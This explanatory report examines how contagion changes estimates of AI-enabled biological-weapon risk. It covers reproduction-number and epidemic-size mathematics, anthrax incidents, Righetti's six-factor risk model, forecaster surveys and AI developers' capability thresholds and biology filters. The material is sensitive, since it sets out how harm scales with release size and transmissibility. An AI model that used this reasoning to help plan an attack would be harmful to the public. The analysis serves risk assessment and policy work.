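# Contagious and non-contagious biological agents in estimates of AI-enabled biological risk

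## How harm grows with and without contagion

Biological weapons use pathogens, or toxins that living things produce, to injure or kill. Some of these agents are contagious, meaning they pass from person to person, as influenza does. Others rarely or never do. The standard example of a non-contagious agent is anthrax, which people ordinarily catch from infected animals or animal products. Toxins such as ricin are also non-contagious. Contagion affects how much harm an AI-assisted biological attack could do, because a contagious agent can keep spreading after its release, while a non-contagious one harms only the people the attack reaches.

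*Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defines an infectious agent as one that multiplies within the person who has it, and a contagious agent as one that spreads from that person to others. A non-contagious agent can therefore still be infectious, as anthrax is. According to the report, most agents that states had considered for warfare were also infectious but not contagious. A contagious agent might cause an epidemic that reached the attacker's own troops and population, or countries that had no part in the war.

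"Uplift" is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift does not by itself give an estimate of deaths. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes if a study shows that an AI system lets more science graduates complete a difficult piece of laboratory work.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) splits the risk into a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and pairs each scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. Walsh illustrates this with an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people answered planning questions, half using only the internet and half using a chatbot as well. He uses the accuracy of their answers as a stand-in for the probability of success and sets the consequence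 at a notional 100,000 deaths. Expected deaths, or probability multiplied by deaths, come to 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, which implies probabilities of 0.5% and 1.7%. The result therefore depends as much on the assumed 100,000 deaths as on the experiment. If the attack killed 66 people, the number of deaths investigators documented after a Soviet anthrax leak in 1979, the same increase in probability would add less than one expected death.

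### Attacks without onward spread

In a point-source attack, every victim is someone whom the original release reached. The death toll is a product of four factors:

deaths = attacks × people exposed per attack × share of them infected × share of the infected who die

The number of attacks depends on how often the attacker can act before running out of means or getting caught. The number of people exposed depends on the size of the release and how many people are in its path. The share of them infected (or poisoned, for a toxin) depends on the dose they receive. The share of those who then die depends on which agent the attacker picks and on medical care, which the attacker does not control. Treatment and protection can only reduce the total harm from an attack.

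Harm therefore grows in proportion to effort. To double the deaths, an attacker must double the number of attacks, the number of people exposed, or one of the two shares, neither of which can exceed 100%. AI assistance could raise any of these factors, but the attacker still has to do whatever causes the extra deaths.

### When an outbreak dies out

The central quantity for a contagious agent is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value in a population where nobody is immune, and R refers to that value here unless otherwise stated. R depends on how people live and mix as well as on the pathogen.

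Suppose that R is below 1. One initial case leads on average to R further cases, those lead to R² more, and so on. The whole chain averages

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

cases, counting the first. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, compare a poorly adapted pathogen with R = 0.1, for which the average is about 1.1 cases, with a nearly adapted one at R = 0.9, for which it is 10. Neither can sustain itself among people, though the second can cause much larger clusters. For an attack, the consequence is that the point-source formula still holds once its result is multiplied by 1/(1 − R). Deaths remain proportional to the size of the release.

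Above R = 1 an outbreak may take off, that is, grow into an epidemic. It may also die out by chance while it is still small, because the first few patients happen to infect nobody. Call the probability of dying out from one initial case q. The outbreak dies out only if every chain that the first patient starts also dies out, so q has to satisfy an equation that involves itself. If the first patient infects k people with probability p(k), then

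q = p(0) + p(1)q + p(2)q² + …

and the answer is the smallest non-negative solution, a general rule set out in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*. One convenient assumption is that the number infected per case follows a geometric distribution, in which zero is the commonest outcome and each higher number is less likely than the last by a constant ratio. The equation then becomes q = 1/(1 + R(1 − q)), which rearranges to (1 − q)(1 − Rq) = 0. Its solutions are 1 and 1/R. When R exceeds 1 the smaller is 1/R, so at R = 2 a single case has an even chance of leading nowhere.

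The geometric assumption strongly affects the estimated chance of take-off. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) compares a Poisson distribution, under which patients differ little in how many people they infect, with a much more uneven one in which a few "superspreaders" cause most infections. At R = 2, the equation gives a chance of take-off from one case of about 80% under the Poisson distribution, 50% under the geometric and about 16% under the uneven one. Transmission of real diseases can be very uneven. The model in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10% of infectious people may have caused 80% of onward infections, so many introductions of the virus could have died out even though its R was between 2 and 3.

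A deliberate release may start with more than one case. If n initial cases start independent chains of infection, the outbreak fails only if every chain dies out, which has probability qⁿ. With ten initial cases and R = 2, that probability falls to about 0.1% under the geometric assumption and about 17% under the uneven one. Release size therefore also matters for a contagious agent, mainly because a larger release makes take-off more likely.

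### How far an epidemic goes

Once an epidemic is under way it grows until it runs short of people to infect. Let z be the share of the population that it eventually infects. If people mix at random and everyone starts out equally susceptible, a person receives on average Rz infectious contacts over the whole epidemic, and the probability of receiving none is exp(−Rz). Those who receive none are the ones who escape, which gives the final-size equation:

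z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Zero is always a solution for the share of the population infected, and it is the only one when R, the average number of people each case infects, is at or below 1. Above 1, a second solution appears and rises with R, from about 18% at R = 1.1 to 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2. Superspreading strongly affects whether an epidemic starts, but in the model that Roberts and colleagues use, it does not affect the share infected, which depends only on R.

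The equation also omits the number of initial cases. Suppose that a hypothetical agent kills one in ten of the people it infects, and that a release in a city of one million reaches 10,000 people and infects a tenth of them, so the outbreak begins with 1,000 cases. Nobody is immune, and nobody takes precautions. The table gives average deaths for three values of R, with the geometric assumption in the last row.

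| Situation | R = 0 | R = 0.8 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 initial cases, city of 1 million | 100 | 500 | about 80,000 |
| 2,000 initial cases, same city | 200 | 1,000 | about 80,000 |
| 1,000 initial cases, population of 10 million | 100 | 500 | about 800,000 |
| 1 initial case, city of 1 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 40,000 |

Doubling the release doubles the deaths in the first two columns but hardly changes them in the third, where population size determines the total. The 40,000 in the bottom row is an average of two outcomes, an outbreak that dies out almost at once and one that kills about 80,000 people.

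The agent at R = 0.8 is contagious, but its harm follows the same rule as that of the agent at R = 0 and is only five times as large. For the scale of harm, whether R is above or below 1 therefore matters more than whether an agent spreads at all. Epidemiologists call outbreaks below this threshold "self-limited", a term that *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* applies to diseases with weak human-to-human transmission. The distinction is less clear very close to R = 1, where chains of transmission become so long that even a self-limited outbreak can infect much of a small population. R can also change, and Arinaminpathy and McLean model pathogens whose R starts well below 1 and rises above it as they adapt to human hosts.

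The size of the release does not set the limit on the harm from a contagious agent. Writers sometimes describe this harm as growing "without bound", which is defensible in that sense but literally false, since an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are.

The 80% figure for R = 2 also assumes that people don't change their behavior. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to COVID-19 deaths in 20 US locations between March and July 2020. Models in which people cut their contacts as deaths rose fitted better in at least 18 of the 20. They also proved, for the class of models they studied, that at any given R₀ a model without such changes overstates the total number of infections. Vaccines, treatment and isolation lower the toll further. Walsh adds that a more severe disease may provoke a stronger public health response,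 so a deadlier pathogen does not always cause more deaths.

### The historical record

The best-documented large release of a non-contagious agent was the accidental escape of anthrax spores from a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a list of compensated families, gravestones, autopsy notes and household interviews. They counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors in a city of 1.2 million. They could map the daytime whereabouts of 66 of these 77 patients, and 60 of those fell within a narrow zone about 4 km long that began at the facility and ran parallel to the wind on 2 April.

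Sverdlovsk closely fits the point-source pattern. Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that anyone caught the disease from another person. New cases still appeared for nearly six weeks because some people fell ill long after breathing in the spores, so a drawn-out outbreak does not by itself indicate contagion. At a ceramics factory inside the zone, 18 of about 1,500 daytime employees became ill, an infection rate of 1 to 2%. These observed figures are incomplete. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official count as 96 cases and 66 deaths, notes witness claims of about 105 deaths and a published figure as high as a thousand, and treats the true toll as unknown.

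The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. This observed death count is more certain than the number of infections. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives 17 infections, while other accounts give 22.

Much larger numbers for anthrax come from models. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that one very large anthrax attack on a city could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. It multiplied the area in which unprotected people would receive a fatal dose by a population density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre. For example, an area of 140 square kilometres gives 420,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The rest of the range comes from different weather conditions, which change the area. The Office called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and meant the figures for rough comparison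 with nuclear and chemical weapons.

The low end of that range is still about 2,000 times the documented toll at Sverdlovsk. The gap is partly due to the larger release in the model and partly to the share of people infected. In the model, at least half the people in the area receive a fatal dose, whereas 1 to 2% of the workers at the ceramics factory fell ill. The Sverdlovsk leak was accidental and far smaller than the modeled attack, so it cannot refute the estimate, but no attack has tested the estimate either. The estimate is best read as a figure for an attacker who succeeds at every step against people with no protection.

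Millett and Snyder-Beattie use Japan's biological warfare in China to illustrate how harm can grow when an outbreak spreads. Attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. They also list a regional anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases, which was allegedly deliberate, though this is unconfirmed. Non-contagious agents can also cause large outbreaks, since anthrax can reach many people through animals without passing between humans.

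Natural epidemics provide the longest record. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. At least 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people. At the high end, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that an epidemic ten times as intense, measured in deaths per year relative to world population, is only about five times as rare. A few extreme events therefore account for much of the average harm. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed an estimated 20 to 100 million people, a wide range because much of the world recorded deaths poorly.

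For 2020 to 2023, WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) gives 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths and a modelled estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. The excess deaths include COVID-19 deaths that countries did not report and deaths from disrupted health care.

The historical record is better evidence of how far a contagious agent can spread than of how often an attack with one would start a large outbreak, because outbreaks that ended after a handful of cases are mostly missing from the chronicles historians use to count epidemics. The death tolls of contagious and non-contagious agents also overlap. Many epidemics killed fewer people than the lowest modelled toll of a major anthrax attack, and the highest modelled toll, 3 million, is nearly half the reported deaths from COVID-19. Righetti's study of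 AI and bioterrorism defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen. The 2001 anthrax letters killed too few people to meet that definition, and anthrax is not transmissible in this sense. An anthrax attack on the scale modelled by the Office of Technology Assessment would exceed the death threshold many times over but still not count as an epidemic, and Righetti leaves anthrax to a separate analysis.

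## Why estimates of AI-enabled risk concentrate on epidemics

Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, sets anthrax aside mainly because he expects it to cause fewer deaths than epidemics. Most biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and together they killed nine people, five of them through the 2001 anthrax letters. For such attacks to cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year, there would have to be more than ten a year that each killed more than 100 people. He thinks this is unlikely, especially since societies would strengthen their defenses after the first few.

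An epidemic can reach the same figure without a series of attacks. Righetti starts from an average of 300,000 deaths per epidemic, which he takes from the historical data of Marani and colleagues. If an AI system added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an outbreak, expected deaths would rise by

0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 a year

That increase amounts to one extra epidemic every 200 years. Attacks that killed 100 people each would have to happen 15 times a year to add as many deaths.

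The non-contagious side of this comparison is based on the historical record, while the 0.5-point figure for epidemics is an illustration, and no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. The argument shows that even a small rise in epidemic risk would matter, but it isn't evidence that AI would cause such a rise.

Righetti adds that an attacker who wants to kill 100 people has other means, such as explosives, whereas only a weapon of mass destruction could plausibly kill 300,000. AI help with a small biological attack might therefore change the attacker's choice of weapon but add few deaths.

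### Why mass anthrax is an exception

The ten-attacks argument doesn't cover every non-contagious agent. Righetti accepts that the 1993 estimate for a very large anthrax attack, 130,000 to 3 million deaths, is of the same order as a pandemic. He excludes such an attack because he concludes that a lone attacker could not carry it out, though a moderately resourced group might. It might require industrial-scale production and difficult further processing, and would involve about 20,000 times as much material as the 2001 anthrax letters.

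He defines lone attackers as individuals, or groups of up to five, who act without direction from a terrorist organization or a state. He focuses on them because AI could make the most difference to people who would fail today. He cites one expert assessment that put a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen at 0 to 5%, and a highly skilled individual's at 55 to 75%.

Mass anthrax therefore drops out because of the choice of attacker. An analysis of better-resourced groups would have to put it back.

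### The six factors

For lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, Righetti multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × attempts × take-off × deaths per epidemic

- **People** are those with enough money to make an attempt, in three groups by education.
- **Laboratory success** is the share of each group who could make a known virus under good conditions, given the effort they would be willing to put in.
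- **Practical success** is the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, including law enforcement. Some of the summary tables label this factor as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate.
- **Attempts** are the share who would spend at least a month on such a project in a given year.
- **Take-off** is the chance that a release causes at least 10,000 deaths.
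- **Deaths per epidemic** are the deaths that follow if it does.

The evidence is best for the first and last factors, where census data and the history of natural pandemics help, and poor for attempts. Righetti compared past efforts to obtain biological weapons, attempts to assassinate US presidents, and surveys of extremist beliefs, but his range for each group still spans a factor of about 100.

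Righetti estimates the chance of take-off by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Only the 80% is take-off in the narrow sense, the chance that a spreading pathogen escapes early extinction, so most of the doubt is about whether the agent could sustain an epidemic at all.

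He uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, about eight times the figure in his simpler argument. The higher figure depends heavily on extreme events. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

The table gives his central values. Where a cell has three numbers, they refer to people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and other people. Brackets give 90% ranges.

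| Factor or result | Baseline | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps find new viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | same | same |
| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | as in previous column |
| Practical success | 67% / 26% / 26% | same | same |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | as in previous column |
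| Take-off | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| **Yearly epidemic risk** | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | about 50,000 (3,000–984,000) |

Righetti ties the AI scenarios to hypothetical test results. In the first scenario, a controlled trial finds that an AI system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding virology procedure by 10 percentage points. A second trial finds that graduates using AI write attack plans that an expert panel rates "satisfactory". In the last column, most judges on a national security panel also consider an AI-assisted virus design likely to rival COVID-19. All the figures are for the risk before developers or governments add safeguards.

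In the first scenario, the number of people able to make a known virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the epidemic risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less likely to attempt an attack than biology PhDs. AI helps with planning, but people who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are on average less able than those who don't. These effects roughly cancel, so practical success stays the same.

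### Why the central values do not multiply to the results

Multiplying the numbers in the table does not give the expected deaths in its last row. At baseline, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the reported 2,000.

The difference arises because Righetti gives each factor a range of possible values. He ran 100,000 simulations, each with a random value for every factor, and his headline figures are the medians of the results. Many of the ranges have a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean well above the median.

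Deaths per epidemic are the clearest example. Righetti uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. If 90% of that distribution lies between 100,000 and 10 million deaths, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million, so the 2.5 million in the table is close to a mean. Multiplying the 0.15% by the median instead gives 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000. Adding the figures for three groups of attackers causes a further mismatch, because the median of a sum of skewed quantities generally differs from the sum of their medians.

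Expected deaths, strictly speaking, are the mean of the simulations. If the results are roughly lognormal, the reported range implies a mean about four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline. If the inputs are right, the headline figures are therefore too low as estimates of expected deaths.

### Which factors contagion changes and which AI changes

Contagion mainly affects the last two factors. With the central values, one release of a virus causes on average 20% × 2.5 million = 500,000 deaths. For a non-contagious agent, the number of people killed by the release itself replaces that product.

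In the first AI scenario, AI acts on laboratory success and attempts, which together determine how many attacks happen. Dividing the epidemic risk by the 20% chance of take-off gives a yearly chance of a release of 0.75% at baseline and 5.25% with AI, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. What that increase adds in expected deaths depends on the deaths per release:

| Deaths per release | Added expected deaths per year |
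|---|---|
| 100 (a point-source attack larger than any in the 1970–2019 record) | 4.5 |
| 130,000 (lowest modeled toll of a mass anthrax attack) | 5,850 |
| 500,000 (average for a virus in the model) | 22,500 |

The same AI assistance therefore matters 5,000 times as much in the last row as in the first. The figure in the middle row is about a quarter of the figure in the last, so scale alone can't justify leaving out mass anthrax. Excluding it depends on the claim that a lone attacker could not carry out such an attack even with AI.

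AI affects take-off and deaths per epidemic only when it helps find new viruses. In that case, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths more than triple because each epidemic is deadlier.

Contagion may also reduce the number of attempted attacks. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, and that a contagious agent might deter attackers because it could kill people on their own side. Lone attackers may be less deterred, since they have fewer allies to protect.

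Because the factors multiply, raising two of them together can increase expected deaths far more than raising either alone. In Righetti's estimates, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A trial of laboratory skill can't measure whether AI also makes more people want to try.

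### How far reviewers agreed

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and entered their own values. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's, though somewhat lower for the AI scenario. They estimated the epidemic risk at 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% if AI helps with laboratory work and planning. Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) at baseline to 8,000 (550 to 250,000) with that help.

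The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own, so this agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. Individual reviewers also disagreed widely, and for some factors their ranges did not overlap. The six experts alone gave median expected deaths of 5,000 without AI and 7,000 with it, a 40% rise compared with the sevenfold increase in the original model. Uncertainty also grew along the chain of factors, with the typical range covering about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for epidemic risk and three for deaths.

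Righetti suggests reading his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems at a given level of ability. The model leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents, and it deals mostly with AI spreading existing skills to more people. The estimate is a lower bound only in scope, so the true total could still be below 14,000 deaths a year if he has overestimated how often people attempt attacks or how often outbreaks take off.

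### Surveys that ask only about epidemics

Other forecasts focus on epidemics because their questions are only about epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters on the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

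The survey doesn't estimate deaths, but an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The survey's baseline of 0.3% isn't directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15%, because the survey covers more than lone attackers and its death threshold is ten times as high.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the six-factor model, these safeguards would lower laboratory and practical success but would not change deaths per epidemic.

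Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That met the condition for the 1.5% forecast, though a later experiment gave reason to doubt that test scores translate into practical ability.

The nonprofit Active Site ran that experiment, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, using AI models from mid-2025. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the novices with AI and the internet and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median predictions of 77 forecasters had been 27% with AI and 12% without it. Among the 65 forecasters who answered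 again after learning the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters would raise that estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their risk estimate would thus rise much less than laboratory success. One likely reason is that Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, and more skilled novices would barely change the risk of accidents at professional laboratories. Their question also covers a "disease outbreak" with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A very large anthrax attack could arguably meet that description, so the question excludes non-contagious agents less clearly than the earlier survey did.

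### A model without numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter formula:

risk = N × P × H

Anterola and colleagues use three terms. N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a success, measured in casualties. Righetti's factors fit the same terms. People and attempts make up N, laboratory and practical success make up P, and take-off and deaths per epidemic make up H. Contagion mainly changes H, whereas Anterola and colleagues think AI affects P most immediately.

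Anterola and colleagues calculate P, the probability that an attack succeeds, by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, given success at all the earlier ones. With five stages at 50% each, for example, P is about 3%, and perfect AI help with one stage only doubles it. If one stage has a 1% chance of success, P can't exceed 1% however much AI helps with the others. They therefore give little weight to large gains in knowledge while physical work and hands-on skill remain the bottleneck. They caution, however, that an attacker who can complete a stage in several ways has a better chance than an estimate based on one route would show, and that laboratory automation is already weakening some of the physical barriers.

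For cyberattacks, they fill in a similar formula with incident data and test results. For biology, they give no values for N or H and conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of any of the three terms against past outcomes. They also found no test that covers a whole attack, still has room for scores to rise, and has been validated across companies. Righetti faces the same gaps and fills them with judgment, so his assumptions are open to challenge and his results are no more certain than the judgments behind them.

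Anterola and colleagues also aim their proposed threshold at mass-casualty attacks, the scale that AI companies focus on in their own policies. They acknowledge that California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, sets a much lower threshold, counting an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak exceeded that number, with 66 documented deaths.

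## Which agents AI developers' thresholds and tests cover

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published the fullest account of how contagion affects its priorities. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to biological threats "with pandemic potential". One reason is that such an attack could do so much damage that the expected harm would be substantial even if few people attempted one. The other is that AI could remove barriers of knowledge and skill, so some of the harm would be due to AI. The company cites Righetti's model as evidence that AI could make attacks more likely.

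Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones. It argues that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to intervene first. For example, if police had a 10% chance of stopping the attacker at each attack, the chance of completing 20 attacks would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The argument is weaker for non-contagious biological agents. Anthropic makes it only about chemical weapons, and its discussion of priorities mentions neither toxins nor anthrax. The argument would also apply to small attacks with ricin, but not to a single mass anthrax attack, because the attacker would not have to escape detection repeatedly. Large-scale preparations for such an attack might still attract attention.

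Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, kept the focus on pandemic potential. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this focus and calls a biological attack that can't sustain itself "terrible but a much smaller threat". The August report estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The February report had cited estimates of lost economic output ranging from $8.5 trillion over two years to $28 trillion over six, and 1% of those sums is $85 billion to $280 billion.

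Anthropic also estimated the chance of an attack with a novel weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade for one group. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times as high at both ends and would fit about ten such groups.

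The table shows how much expected deaths depend on the type of agent. It applies the same probabilities to the lowest modeled death toll from a mass anthrax attack and to ten times the reported deaths from COVID-19.

| Deaths per event | Expected deaths per year at 1 in 20,000 per decade | Expected deaths per year at 1 in 50 per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 0.65 | 260 |
| 70 million | 350 | 140,000 |

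The highest probability estimate is 400 times the lowest, and the larger of the two death tolls is about 540 times the smaller. Mowshowitz thinks the probabilities are too low, especially the chance of use, because a weapon could also escape by accident.

### What the thresholds sort by

Anthropic gives priority to pandemic potential but does not mention contagion in either of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", a phrase that could cover anthrax as well as a pandemic virus.

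The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In February, Anthropic described the threat as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support, causing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. This description doesn't name anthrax but would exclude it if damage is measured in deaths, because the highest modeled toll of a mass anthrax attack is below that of COVID-19.

Anthropic has since changed how much help a model must give to reach CB-2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new wording. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario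 but worries that it leaves out other ways AI could help. Anthropic still expects damage from these weapons to be at least ten times that of COVID-19.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. High covers a model that gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI compares such a novel threat to the agents in the top category of a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention list. That category includes both contagious smallpox and non-contagious anthrax, so OpenAI's highest level isn't limited to contagious agents.

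OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, which for the company means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses of at least several hundred billion dollars. A mass anthrax attack would meet this definition, but an outbreak the size of the one in Sverdlovsk would not.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 set a single level for misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition doesn't mention contagion, but a small increase in the chance of an epidemic could meet it when the same increase in the chance of a small ricin attack would not.

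Anterola and colleagues similarly note that OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on the harm that follows. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. The biological thresholds differ in the same way, so a model that could help a novice make only toxins might reach High but add too little expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's level.

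| Threshold | Who receives help | Agents covered | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical and biological weapons | "Catastrophic", with no number |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Groups that lack scarce expertise | Novel chemical and biological weapons | At least ten times COVID-19, as Anthropic expects |
| OpenAI High | People with a basic relevant background | Known chemical and biological threats | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars |
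| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI works alone | Mainly novel threats | Same as High |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Agents in its reference scenarios | "Severe", with no number |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident |

The companies' thresholds mostly classify threats by how novel the weapon is and how skilled the attacker is. Neither criterion separates contagious agents from non-contagious ones, because some known agents, such as smallpox, are contagious, and a novel agent can be a toxin, which doesn't spread between people.

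California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same numbers. An attack with a non-contagious agent could exceed this threshold with a small fraction of the toll in OpenAI's definition. The threshold applies to a single incident, so a series of small attacks might not count even if together they killed several hundred people.

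California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to set their thresholds at 50 deaths. Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms such as existential threats, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A non-contagious attack that killed 100 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but fall well below the harms that Anthropic's risk reports focus on. In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy proposal that lists biological weapons among its priority risks, without separating contagious agents from others.

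Safeguards can also cover more than the priority threats. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models when it came out, passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. Toxicology includes toxins, so the restrictions are not limited to contagious agents. In August, Anthropic narrowed its filters to interrupt fewer harmless biology questions, but it kept the restrictions on all three fields. The change cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests.

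### Where current models stand

As of October, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as models that the company treats as CB-1 but not CB-2. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI applied its safeguards for the High level in biology for the first time, to ChatGPT agent.

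Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model gives significant help with known weapons. CB-1 covers all known chemical and biological weapons, so the classification doesn't show whether a model would help more with a contagious virus or with a toxin.

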